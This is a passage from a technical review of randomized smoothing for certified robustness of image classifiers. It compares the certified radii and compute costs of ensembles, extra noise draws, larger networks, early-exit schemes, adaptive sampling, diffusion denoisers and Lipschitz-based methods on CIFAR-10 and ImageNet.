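| 0.99 | 1.98σ | 2.21σ | 2.29σ | 2.33σ |
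| 1 | 2.46σ | 3.20σ | 3.81σ | no limit |

Cutting the number of draws from 100,000 to 1,000 reduces the radius by 12% to 14% in the two middle rows, close to the 16% that the rule predicts. The radius falls by almost half in the top row, where the margin of error is large compared with the distance to 1/2. It falls by 35% in the bottom row, because using fewer draws lowers the maximum radius. Base classifiers that are very consistent under noise, including good ensembles, have many images near the bottom row, so their radii shrink more than the rule predicts.

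Seferis, Wu and colleagues tested the rule on LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers text prompts about images. They added noise to the image, and a second model judged whether each answer was harmful. On average, 100 draws gave about 60% of the radius from 1,000 draws and about half of the radius from 10,000. They report good agreement with the rule, but the ratios would be similar (61% and 47%) if every answer fell in the same class, which gives the maximum radius for each number of draws.

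The 2024 paper also proposes using the formula to stop early when more draws could not raise the radius to the required level. Stopping this way is safe if the user then abstains. A user who sees a promising prediction, adds draws and tests again has run two tests and must divide α between them.

### Running fewer members on each draw

The other way to reduce computation is to skip members while keeping the number of draws unchanged. K-consensus, by Horváth and colleagues, runs the members in a fixed order, from most to least accurate on noisy held-out images. The first K members run on each noisy copy. If they all predict the same class, the ensemble returns it. Otherwise the remaining members run too, and the ensemble averages all the logits as usual.

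The early answer can differ from that of the full ensemble. For example, two members may agree on "cat" when the average of all ten would favor "dog". The certificate remains valid, as with SWEEN's early exit, because the rule always assigns the same class to a given noisy copy. The certificate covers the shortened ensemble's prediction, not the full ensemble's, so the user must apply the same rule at prediction time.

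The decision to skip members must depend only on the noisy copy. If the ensemble skipped members whenever the first one returned the class guessed from the original image, the guess could change for a perturbed image, and the certificate would then apply to a different base classifier. Skipping members once the running count looks safe would also be a problem, because the draws would no longer be independent trials of one fixed classifier.

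The table shows the effect of K-consensus on ten consistency-trained ResNet-110 networks at σ = 0.25:

| Members that must agree | ACR | Share of the ensemble's gain | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (a single network) | 0.546 | 0% | 10.0 |
| 2 | 0.576 | 81% | 3.3 |
| 3 | 0.581 | 95% | 2.3 |
| 5 | 0.583 | 100% | 1.6 |
| 10 (all members run) | 0.583 | 100% | 1.0 |

With K = 2, the first two networks agreed on 86% of the noisy copies, so about three networks ran per draw on average.

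A smaller ensemble without early exit may do just as well as a large one with K-consensus. With 50 ResNet-20 networks, K = 2 gave an ACR of 0.544 and took as much time per draw as running 7.7 networks. Plain ensembles of three and five such networks reached 0.544 and 0.547 in less time. K-consensus is more useful for keeping nearly all of a large ensemble's accuracy. With K = 10, the 50 networks kept their full ACR of 0.551 in half the time.

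### SWEEN's confidence-based exit

SWEEN, the weighted ensemble by Liu and colleagues, uses the members' probabilities, not their agreement, to decide when to stop. It runs the members in order of decreasing weight. If the first member's top probability exceeds a set threshold, the ensemble returns that class. Otherwise it adds one member at a time and updates the weighted average until the top class's average probability exceeds 1/2 by a margin that grows with the disagreement among the members run so far.

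This margin resembles a confidence bound and has its own significance level, which is unrelated to the certificate's failure probability. If the rule stops too early, the shortened ensemble may make a worse prediction on that noisy copy, but the certificate stays valid.

The table shows the results for SWEEN-6 with Gaussian augmentation on CIFAR-10. Without the early exit, each image takes 600,600 network runs:

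| σ | Runs per image with early exit | Average members per draw | ACR without and with early exit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 246,981 | 2.5 | 0.560 to 0.547 |
| 0.5 | 349,805 | 3.5 | 0.680 to 0.672 |
| 1.0 | 431,148 | 4.3 | 0.626 to 0.624 |

At σ = 0.25, the shortened ensemble needs 59% fewer runs and keeps 81% of the gain over the best single member. At higher noise levels, members are less often confident, so more of them run and less accuracy is lost.

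The number of runs is only a rough measure of time, because SWEEN-6 combines networks of different depths. Liu and colleagues count about six times as many operations in one run of ResNet-110 as in one run of ResNet-20. If the deeper networks have the largest weights, they run first, and the time saved is smaller than the table suggests.

### Combining both savings

Horváth and colleagues also combined CERTIFYADP with K-consensus for their ten consistency-trained ResNet-110 networks at σ = 0.25, with K = 5. The speed-ups are relative to CERTIFY with all ten members:

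| Target radius | Speed-up from CERTIFYADP alone | Speed-up with both | Draws settled by five members |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 68 | 67 | 39% |
| 0.75 | 5.8 | 10.1 | 88% |

The 67-fold speed-up comes almost entirely from adaptive sampling. At radius 0.25, a large share of the draws goes to the few images with success probabilities near 0.84, on which the members often disagree. At radius 0.75, an image must have a success probability near 0.9987 to stay in the test for long, so the first five members usually agree. K-consensus then comes close to its maximum speed-up, a factor of two when five of ten members run.

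### Predicting the certificate instead of sampling

Surrogate methods such as RRISE, by Park and colleagues, avoid most of the sampling by predicting the outcome of certification. This can be much faster than even 100 draws from a large ensemble, but a prediction cannot by itself give CERTIFY's guarantee. The Clopper-Pearson bound holds for each image because it uses draws from that image. A predictor's error rate can only be measured on other images, so any guarantee based on it is an average over similar data. That guarantee may fail on unusual inputs, including ones an attacker has chosen.

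A second network can be used without this weakness. Voráček describes work by Ugare and colleagues (2024), who certify a faster auxiliary network and then transfer the certificates to the original one.

A predicted radius can also help without weakening the guarantee if it only sets the target for CERTIFYADP or a confidence sequence, because the target is then fixed before the test draws. A prediction that is too high makes the test abstain, and one that is too low gives the image a smaller radius than it could have had.

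## More networks, more noise draws or a larger network

Certifying one image with CERTIFY costs

k × (n₀ + n) × c,

where k is the number of members, n₀ + n is the number of noise draws (usually 100,100) and c is the cost of running one member once. Ten times the computation can therefore pay for ten members, about ten times as many draws, or a network that takes ten times as long to run.

Extra noise draws need no training, and they don't slow prediction for a user who only wants the predicted class and stops after about 100 draws. Extra ensemble members and larger networks take more compute to train and make every prediction slower, but they change the smoothed classifier itself, whereas extra draws only tighten the bound on its success probability.

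### Networks against draws

For an image with p_A = 0.90, unlimited draws would give a radius only 1.3% larger than 100,000 draws do, while raising p_A to 0.95 would increase the radius by 28%. An ensemble may not raise p_A that far. In the two-class Gaussian model with ζ = 0.82, ten members raise it only to 0.92.

The table uses that model to compare four ways of certifying an image. It gives the radius for a typical count of successes, with α = 0.001. The methods in the second and third columns take about 100,000 network runs, and those in the last two take about a million.

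| Success probability of one network | 1 network, 100,000 draws | 10 networks, 10,000 draws | 1 network, 1,000,000 draws | 10 networks, 100,000 draws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 0.24σ | 0.24σ | 0.25σ | 0.26σ |
| 0.90 | 1.26σ | 1.34σ | 1.28σ | 1.38σ |
| 0.99 | 2.29σ | 2.40σ | 2.31σ | 2.50σ |
| 0.99993 | 3.5σ | 3.2σ | 3.7σ | 3.7σ |
| 1 | 3.81σ | 3.20σ | 4.35σ | 3.81σ |

With a million runs, ten networks do better until the true radius reaches about 3.8σ, which is also the largest radius that 100,000 draws can certify. With 100,000 runs, they do better for success probabilities between about 0.6 and 0.999. Someone who can already take 100,000 draws might therefore gain by taking fewer draws from more networks, unless many of the images have a true radius close to the largest that the draws can certify.

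Horváth and colleagues compare a 191% gain from using 50 networks with a 28% gain from taking 50 times as many noise draws. The 191% overstates the gain over a typical trained network. The 28% is also high, because it starts from only 1,000 draws. It is consistent with a success probability of about 0.7, at which going from 100,000 draws to five million would add only about 2%.

They also tested the trade-off on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-110 networks at σ = 0.5. In the table, the second and third rows for each training method use the same number of network runs:

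| Training | Networks | Draws | ACR | Radius 0 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.75 | Radius 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian | 1 | 100,000 | 0.535 | 65.8% | 22.0% | 6.6% | 0% |
| Gaussian | 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.552 | 65.8% | 22.4% | 7.0% | 3.8% |
| Gaussian | 10 | 100,000 | 0.648 | 69.0% | 29.8% | 9.6% | 0% |
| Consistency | 1 | 100,000 | 0.708 | 63.2% | 36.0% | 16.4% | 0% |
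| Consistency | 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.752 | 63.2% | 36.4% | 17.8% | 14.6% |
| Consistency | 10 | 100,000 | 0.756 | 65.0% | 38.6% | 19.8% | 0% |

At every reported radius up to 1.75, the ensemble certifies more images than the single network with ten times the draws. The single network certifies more only at 2.0, which is above 1.9, the largest radius that 100,000 draws can certify.

With consistency training, extra noise draws and an ensemble give nearly the same ACR. Most of the gain from extra draws comes from radii above 1.9, while all of the ensemble's gain comes from smaller radii.

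The number of draws can change which classifier has the higher ACR. Sun and colleagues give an example with two equally common classes. One classifier always predicts the same class, and the other has a success probability of 0.9 on every input. The first classifier has the higher ACR with 50 draws, the lower one with 100 and the higher one again with 200. Comparing certified accuracy at the radius of interest avoids this problem.

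The pattern was the same on ImageNet with consistency-trained ResNet-50 networks at σ = 1.0. Tripling the draws raised the ACR from 1.022 to 1.060, and using three networks raised it to 1.108. At radius 3.5, the single network certified 13.4% of the images with the usual draws and 14.2% with the extra ones, while three networks certified 16.4%. At radius 4.0, the single network with extra draws certified 11.4% of the images, and the ensemble certified none.

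Even for radii beyond the ceiling, extra draws may not be the best choice, because a higher noise level raises the ceiling without them. At radius 2.0 on CIFAR-10, a single consistency-trained network with σ = 1.0 and 100,000 draws certifies 17.4% of the images, compared with 14.6% for σ = 0.5 and a million draws. However, the higher noise level lowers accuracy at radius 0 from 63.2% to 45.4%. Extra draws therefore make most sense for someone who needs a few very large radii but cannot give up accuracy at smaller ones.

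### Networks against size

A larger network is worth the extra compute only if it is more consistent under noise, and in experiments by Horváth and colleagues, extra depth hardly helped. ResNet-110 has 6.4 times as many parameters as ResNet-20 and takes five times as long to certify. With Gaussian augmentation, ResNet-110 and ResNet-20 had ACRs of 0.450 and 0.434 at σ = 0.25, 0.535 and 0.534 at σ = 0.5, and 0.532 and 0.538 at σ = 1.0.

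Small ensembles do well against such a weak competitor. With Gaussian augmentation at σ = 0.25, three ResNet-20 networks reach 0.486 with 47% of ResNet-110's parameters. Horváth and colleagues report that, with consistency training, five are enough to outperform a ResNet-110 while using 79% as many parameters. At σ = 0.25, however, the five networks lead by only 0.547 to 0.546, and at radius 0 they trail by 73.0% to 75.6%.

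Five ResNet-20 networks take as long to certify as one ResNet-110, and 50 take as long as ten ResNet-110s. The table compares them at σ = 0.5. The times are for one RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, and the certification times cover 500 images. Training times are for consistency training, and Gaussian augmentation takes about half as long.

| Base classifier | Training hours | Certification hours | ACR, Gaussian | ACR, consistency |
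| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 ResNet-20 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.534 | 0.691 |
| 5 ResNet-20 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 0.615 | 0.723 |
| 1 ResNet-110 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 0.535 | 0.708 |
| 50 ResNet-20 | 39 | 41.3 | 0.630 | 0.729 |
| 10 ResNet-110 | 33 | 41.2 | 0.648 | 0.756 |

With about four hours for certification, five small networks beat one large one. With 41 hours, ten large networks beat 50 small ones for both training methods at all three noise levels. Averaging cannot remove the variation that the members share, so once an ensemble has five or ten members, better members help more than additional ones. The larger networks also gained more from averaging. At σ = 0.25 with consistency training, ten ResNet-110 networks gained 7% over one, while ten ResNet-20 networks gained 4%. Larger networks may differ more from one another in how they respond to noise, but ζ was estimated only for ResNet-20.

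Liu and colleagues also compared training times. Their SWEEN-3 ensemble of three small networks, trained with MACER, reached an ACR of 0.727 at σ = 0.5, against 0.726 for a ResNet-110. Training took 33.9 hours for the ensemble, including its ensemble weights, and 49.4 hours for the single network. With three graphics cards, the members could train in parallel in about 14 hours. The ensemble also needs 35% fewer operations per noise draw, so certification should take less computation.

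SWEEN-3 and ResNet-110 have equal ACR, but SWEEN-3 certifies fewer images at small radii (64.7% against 66% at radius 0) and more at large ones (14.6% against 12% at 1.75). The ResNet-110 scores come from the original MACER paper, not from a new run. With Gaussian augmentation, where Liu and colleagues trained all the networks themselves, SWEEN-3 beat ResNet-110 at every radius and noise level.

These results are good evidence against making a CIFAR-10 residual network deeper, but weak evidence about network size in general. ResNet-20 and ResNet-110 differ in depth, so comparing them does not test wider networks or other designs. The ImageNet experiments do not compare the ensembles with any network larger than ResNet-50.

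More recent experiments leave the question open. Sadig and colleagues still use ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 for TinyImageNet, and they compare an ensemble of five networks with a single network the size of one member. On 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, they report 162 to 171 seconds for their ensembles and 33 seconds for one network, which confirms that computation time grows in proportion to the number of members. These times are far too short for 100,000 draws per image, so they are probably prediction times. Park and colleagues test newer designs, including a small vision transformer, but only as single networks.

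Work on deterministic certificates has moved toward much larger models. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends these certificates to networks with a billion parameters, which suggests that a larger network can be worth the extra computation, though under a different certification method from randomized smoothing. The paper also criticizes randomized smoothing for its failure probability, α, and the computation needed to reduce it. The extra computation is moderate, since lowering α from 0.001 to one in a million takes about 2.4 times as many noise draws for the same margin of error.

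### The gain from each added member

By the variance formula, adding the k-th member removes

(1 − ζ)/(k(k − 1))

of one network's variance. The second member accounts for half of the removable variance, the third for a sixth, the fourth for a twelfth and the tenth for a ninetieth. Each of them adds the same amount to the certification bill.

The measured gains follow this closely. The table shows the average gain per added ResNet-20 at σ = 0.25:

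| Members added | Share of removable variance, per member | ACR gain per member, Gaussian | ACR gain per member, consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2nd and 3rd | 33% | 0.026 | 0.008 |
| 4th and 5th | 7% | 0.007 | 0.0015 |
| 6th to 10th | 2% | 0.002 | 0 |
| 11th to 50th | 0.2% | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |

ImageNet results from Horváth and colleagues provide a second check. They cover one, two and three similar ResNet-50 networks in four settings. The third network should add a third as much to the ACR as the second, and it added between 27% and 38% as much. With consistency training at σ = 1.0, for example, the second network added 0.064 and the third added 0.022.

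Most users therefore have little reason to use more than three to five members. Ten can be worthwhile when the members are already the best networks available, because there is then no way to improve that takes less compute.

A better training method often takes less compute than a larger ensemble. At σ = 0.5, one consistency-trained ResNet-110 has an ACR of 0.708, compared with 0.648 for an ensemble of ten Gaussian-trained ones. It needs 3.3 hours of training instead of 17, and a tenth of the certification time. But its accuracy at radius 0 is lower, 63.2% compared with 69.0%, so the ensemble is still better when small perturbations matter most.

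Training can also take too long to repeat. One ResNet-110 takes 103 hours to train with SmoothAdv at σ = 0.25, so training ten takes about 43 days on a single card, and the ensemble raises ACR by 0.033.

### Who should pay for an ensemble

Ensembles suit offline certification best, because nobody is waiting for the answer and the work divides easily among graphics cards. Certifying 500 ImageNet images on two cards took 8.75 hours with one ResNet-50 and 26.2 hours with three. At that rate, the full ImageNet validation set of 50,000 images would take about 1,750 card-hours with one network and 5,200 with three. Park and colleagues estimate over 1,500 hours for one network, based on older timings.

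Consistency training for three of these ImageNet networks took about 1,000 card-hours, far more than certifying 500 images. The extra training therefore takes more compute than certification in a small evaluation, but less on the full validation set.

If the user fixes the radius in advance, adaptive sampling shortens certification for both a single network and an ensemble, and it reduces the ratio between their times. At radius 0.25 and σ = 0.25, the reported speed-ups reduce certification time to about 7 minutes for one consistency-trained ResNet-110 and 36 minutes for an ensemble of ten. The ensemble then takes about five times as long as the single network, rather than ten times, because fewer of its images lie close to the threshold. It certifies 70.4% of the images, compared with 66.0% for the single network. At radius 0.75, with adaptive sampling alone, the ensemble still takes about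 nine times as long.

For live prediction, the choice depends on whether the user needs a certificate for each input. The ResNet-110 timings work out to about 3,400 network runs per second, so a prediction from 100 draws takes 0.03 seconds with one network and 0.3 seconds with ten, which many applications could tolerate. A certificate from CERTIFY takes 30 seconds with one network and five minutes with ten. Both are too slow for live use, so reducing the number of draws matters more than choosing the ensemble's size.

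RRISE, by Park and colleagues, replaces 10,000 draws with one run of a trained surrogate network. It uses less total compute than ordinary sampling after 50,000 to 100,000 inputs, and less than adaptive sampling after about 200,000. The first range roughly matches the sizes of the training sets, since building the surrogate means sampling every training image once. An ensemble would multiply the compute for both the initial sampling and the sampling RRISE replaces by the same factor, so these thresholds should barely change, and each later input would save more compute. However, the main experiments allow a failure probability of 25%, far above the usual 0.1%.

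*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* avoids most of the sampling by calculating how noise passes through a locally linear approximation of the network. It reports certification nearly ten times as fast on ordinary hardware, and up to 494 times as fast on small devices such as the Raspberry Pi 4. The approximation may be unreliable at high noise levels, where Horváth and colleagues found that local linearity no longer holds.

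An ensemble needs less memory than its total size suggests, because its members can be loaded one at a time. Three ResNet-50 networks have 77 million parameters, which take up about 300 megabytes at standard precision, but a user can run one member on all the noise draws, save its scores, and then load the next. Every member must be run on the same noise, so the user has to regenerate it from a saved random seed. For CIFAR-10, the saved scores for 100,000 draws take up about 4 megabytes. This works for offline certification, but swapping networks for every live prediction would be slow. If a device must keep the whole base classifier loaded, a few small networks are a better choice. Three ResNet-20s need less than half the memory of one ResNet-110 and, with Gaussian augmentation, give larger certificates.

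## Reducing variance without training several networks

A single trained classifier can provide part of an ensemble's benefit. Designers can have it label several denoised versions of each noisy copy, take a vote among its predictions under random changes to its weights, or design it to be less sensitive to noise.

### Removing the noise before classifying

Denoised smoothing, which Salman and colleagues introduced in 2020, puts a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. The denoiser is a network that estimates the clean image from a noisy copy. The classifier labels this estimate, so it does not need training on noisy images. The radius theorem applies unchanged because the denoiser and classifier together form one base classifier.

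Horváth and colleagues used this design to build an ensemble by putting four pretrained denoisers in front of one standard ResNet-110 and combining the results. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, the ACR rose from 0.378 with the best denoiser to 0.445 with all four. Certified accuracy rose from 36.8% to 45.8% at radius 0.5 and from 19.2% to 29.0% at 0.75, but fell from 76.4% to 75.2% at radius 0.

The ensemble only matches ordinary training. One ResNet-110 trained with Gaussian augmentation has an ACR of 0.450 at this noise level and needs one network run per draw, while the ensemble needs four denoiser runs and four classifier runs. The approach mainly suits someone who cannot retrain the classifier and already has several denoisers.

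Better denoisers have helped much more. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove Gaussian noise step by step. They picked the step whose noise level matches σ and had the model estimate the clean image in a single pass. *DensePure* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) lists certified accuracies on ImageNet at radius 0.5, with 33% for the denoisers of Salman and colleagues and 74% for the diffusion model. Part of the difference comes from a stronger classifier trained on a larger image collection.

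### Voting over repeated denoising runs

One-step denoising estimates the average of the clean images that could have produced the noisy copy. This average can be blurry or lie between two classes. If the diffusion model instead takes several random steps, it produces one plausible clean image, and a different seed produces a different one. DensePure does this 40 times for each noisy copy, with ten steps per run, classifies the 40 images, and returns the majority-vote class.

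The certificate remains valid because the radius theorem also covers base classifiers that are themselves random. An attacker who shifts the image shifts every noisy copy of it but cannot influence the denoiser's seeds, so the seeds do not shrink the radius, whereas separate input noise for each member would. The 40 votes together still count as one success or failure.

The table compares one-step denoising with DensePure, using the same diffusion model and classifier. It gives certified accuracy in percent on 500 images:

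| Dataset and σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 88.0 to 87.6 | 56.2 to 64.6 | 0 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 74.2 to 73.6 | 50.4 to 55.6 | 31.0 to 37.4 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 49.4 to 55.0 | 34.2 to 40.8 | 21.8 to 28.2 | – | – |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 77.2 to 80.2 | 71.8 to 75.6 | 59.8 to 67.0 | 47.0 to 54.6 | 0 |
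| ImageNet, 1.0 | 64.6 to 67.8 | 57.8 to 61.4 | 49.2 to 55.6 | 40.6 to 50.0 | 31.0 to 42.2 |

These gains are as large as those of a ten-network ensemble, but they do not come from voting alone, because DensePure also takes more denoising steps. The extra steps helped when the runs were combined by vote but otherwise lowered certified accuracy, and Xiao and colleagues suspect that the added randomness caused the drop. The vote therefore has to cancel the variation from random denoising before it can improve on the one-step method. Accuracy rose with the number of runs and leveled off at about 40.

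Voting cannot correct errors that come from the noise draw, since all 40 runs start from the same noisy copy. Suppose there are two classes, and a single run is right 80% of the time on some noisy copies and 30% of the time on the others. If the first group makes up 70% of the copies, a single run's overall success probability is 0.65, which gives a radius of 0.39σ. A vote over 40 runs is almost always right on the first group and almost always wrong on the second. This raises the success probability to 0.70 and the radius to 0.52σ, and more runs would add almost nothing.

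With this method, each noise draw takes 400 denoiser evaluations and 40 classifier runs, instead of one of each. With 100,000 draws, a CIFAR-10 image needs 40 million denoiser evaluations. For ImageNet, Xiao and colleagues used 10,000 draws, which still means 4 million per image. They name the computation as the method's limitation and suggest ten runs of two steps each to reduce it.

On CIFAR-10, small networks trained on noisy images remain competitive with DensePure. The best ten-network ensembles of Horváth and colleagues certify 52.4% of images at radius 0.75 and 38.8% at 1.0, compared with 50.4% and 37.4% for DensePure. DensePure does better at smaller radii and much better on ImageNet, where, for example, it certifies 67.0% of images at radius 1.0, compared with 44.6% for the ensembles.

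### Voting over random weights

A network can also vote over random versions of itself. Jin, Yi and Huang (2025), in *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*, study a classifier that adds Gaussian noise u to the weights w and Gaussian noise v to the input. It returns the class c with the largest

P(f_{w+u}(x + v) = c),

where the probability is over both kinds of noise.

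This method averages after smoothing, so with one-sided radii its ACR cannot exceed the mean ACR of the randomly altered networks. To match an ensemble, the classifier would have to combine the outputs of several altered networks on each noisy copy, which would save training time but not certification time.

Jin and colleagues are mainly interested in how well the vote generalizes from training data to new data. For two classes and m training examples, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

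error on new data ≤ margin error on training data + 4√((KL + ln(6m/δ))/(m − 1)).

The margin error is the share of training examples on which the true class fails to win the vote by a margin of γ. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution of random weights has moved from one fixed before training. The proof also requires that, at least half the time, the noise changes no output by more than γ/8. Another theorem extends the guarantee to perturbed inputs. Both guarantees concern the average error over a data distribution, whereas CERTIFY gives a guarantee for one image.

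The bound is too loose to give a useful numerical guarantee for large networks. With 50,000 training images and δ = 0.05, the second term exceeds 1 once KL is above about 3,100. If the prior distribution is centered at zero, as is common in such proofs, the KL for a network with 1.7 million weights stays below this limit only if the norm of the weight noise is at least about 16 times that of the weight vector, which would ruin the accuracy of any trained network.

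The theory is more useful as a guide to training. Both the error bound and the certified radius depend on each layer's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch its input. Jin and colleagues lower these norms by penalizing similarity between the weight vectors in a layer. They report that the penalty improves certified robustness with little extra training time.

### Lipschitz constant, variance and margin

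The layers' spectral norms together limit the network's Lipschitz constant, L, which is the most that its output can change per unit of change in the input. Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, connect it to the variance under noise. By the Gaussian Poincaré inequality,

Var(output on x + ε) ≤ σ²L².

A network with a smaller L therefore has a smaller upper bound on its variance, without any averaging. A small reduction can match an ensemble. In the linear two-class model, ten members with ζ = 0.82 reduce the standard deviation of the margin by 8.5%. One network whose margin gradient is 8.5% shorter gets the same radius, provided that its margin does not shrink. Consistency training also aims to reduce the variance of a single network.

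It is difficult to reduce L without also reducing the margin. Halving all the logits, for example, halves both, so the radius does not change. Forcing L down further during training can also make the network less accurate.

Delattre and colleagues look for a better balance between margin and variance in the step that turns logits into probabilities. CERTIFY records each draw as 1 or 0, which gives the largest margin but can turn small fluctuations into large ones. If the probability of the true class varies slightly and symmetrically around 1/2, picking the top class yields a variance of 1/4, the highest possible. Softmax probabilities vary less, but their margins are smaller. Sparsemax lies in between and can give unlikely classes a probability of exactly zero.

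Their method, LVM-RS, tries all three options with 50 temperatures, which sharpen or flatten the probabilities. It picks the combination with the largest estimated radius on a small sample and then uses fresh draws for the certificate. Averaged probabilities are not counts of successes, so the Clopper-Pearson bound does not apply. LVM-RS uses the empirical Bernstein inequality, which limits the sampling error to

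√(2S ln(2/α)/n) + 7 ln(2/α)/(3(n − 1)),

where S is the observed variance.

This reduces a different variance than ensembles do. An ensemble makes the base classifier err on fewer noisy copies, while a smaller S only tightens the estimate of an average. If the average probability is 0.9, S is 0.01 and n is 10,000, the certified radius is 1.25σ, compared with 1.23σ for a count of 90% successes and 1.28σ with unlimited draws. Larger gains require the new probabilities to have a higher average.

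Delattre and colleagues applied LVM-RS to the diffusion denoiser and classifier of Carlini and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rose by 1.8 to 2.8 points, for example from 58.3% to 60.2% at radius 0.5. On ImageNet, it rose by 0 to 2.3 points. These gains are small, but certification took only 0.1% longer on CIFAR-10 and 9% longer on ImageNet.

However, LVM-RS chooses the option and temperature separately for each input, and the choice may change on a perturbed image. Its certificates therefore have the same gap as those for the per-image ensemble weights of Liu, Hoang and colleagues. Fixing one choice for the whole dataset would avoid this, but might reduce the gain.

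Delattre and colleagues also combine smoothing with a known Lipschitz constant. If a network's class probabilities have Lipschitz constant L, the smoothed probabilities have a constant of at most

L(2Φ(1/(2Lσ)) − 1).

At the best noise level, σ = 0.4/L, the bound on the smoothed classifier's Lipschitz constant is 21% lower than the bound from either smoothing or L alone, which makes the certificate about 26% larger. With a CIFAR-10 network built to have L = 5, certified accuracy at radius 0.25 was 27% from L alone, 28% from smoothing alone and 39% from both. These certificates are computed by dividing the margin by the Lipschitz constant, a weaker method than the usual radius formula. A ResNet-110 trained with Gaussian augmentation reaches 60% at the same radius.

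### Recent certified accuracies

Several methods build on diffusion denoisers. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) chooses the noise level for each input. It reports strong results on ImageNet at both small and large radii with modest extra computation, using a denoiser with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 305 million. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu et al., 2025) adapts the denoising steps to the input and uses tools from differential privacy to account for each step. It reports higher certified and standard accuracy on ImageNet. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses the mismatch between denoised images and the images a classifier was trained on.

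The table compares certified accuracies on ImageNet at σ = 0.5, in percent:

| Base classifier | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One ResNet-50, consistency training | 55.4 | 48.8 | 42.2 | 35.0 |
| Three ResNet-50, consistency training | 57.0 | 52.0 | 44.6 | 38.4 |
| One-step diffusion denoising | 77.2 | 71.8 | 59.8 | 47.0 |
| DensePure | 80.2 | 75.6 | 67.0 | 54.6 |
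| *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing* | 79 | 74 | 64 | 56 |

On ImageNet, the choice of base classifier matters far more than ensembling. Replacing the ResNet-50 with a diffusion denoiser and a large pretrained classifier adds 12 to 23 points, while ensembling it with two more ResNet-50s adds 2 to 3.

On CIFAR-10, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports a much higher figure, 81.1% at radius 0.5, but it is not comparable with ordinary certificates. The method replaces the network's noisy outputs with a simpler distribution and samples from that. Its confidence bound covers the sampling error but not the error from the replacement, which can be large. The method's own network was trained without noise. In the same comparison, ordinary sampling at σ = 0.5 shows that the smoothed classifier for networks trained this way is right on only 8.4% of the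 images, so the 81.1% cannot describe the same smoothed classifier.

That comparison also includes ensembles of noise-trained networks. At radius 0.5, using an ensemble instead of a single network raises certified accuracy from 41.4% to 48.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 45.4% to 50.1% on ImageNet, where the experiments use a vision transformer. The CIFAR-10 gain is close to what Horváth and colleagues found. The reported time per image is slightly lower for the ensembles than for a single network, which is puzzling.

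These results do not show how much an ensemble would add to a diffusion-based system. DensePure runs one denoiser repeatedly with one classifier, and the four denoisers Horváth and colleagues used were much weaker than diffusion models.

### Why shared parts should reduce the gain

Averaging k members with correlation ζ leaves a fraction ζ + (1 − ζ)/k of the variance, so anything that makes the members respond alike reduces the gain. A shared denoiser has this effect because, if it makes a noisy image of a cat look like a dog, every classifier receives the same misleading image.

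Suppose half of the noise variance comes from the denoiser's errors and moves all members' margins equally, while the other half has the usual correlation of 0.82. The overall correlation ζ is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.91. In the two-class model, three members increase the radius by 3% instead of 7%, and an unlimited number increase it by 5% instead of 10%.

Sharing a pretrained backbone (the part of a network that extracts image features) should have a similar effect. If the members differ only in their last layer, their margins are different weighted sums of the same fluctuating features. If the whole network is fine-tuned for each member, the members have separate features, but they start from identical weights and may end up more alike than networks trained from scratch. A strong pretrained system may also leave fewer errors for averaging to correct, much as consistency-trained networks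 gain less from ensembling.

This expectation is unproven. A denoiser might mainly remove the variation that the classifiers have in common, which would lower ζ. The four denoisers also gained 17% despite sharing a classifier. A direct test would be to run two classifiers behind one diffusion denoiser on the same noise draws and measure ζ. This needs far fewer draws than certifying an ensemble.
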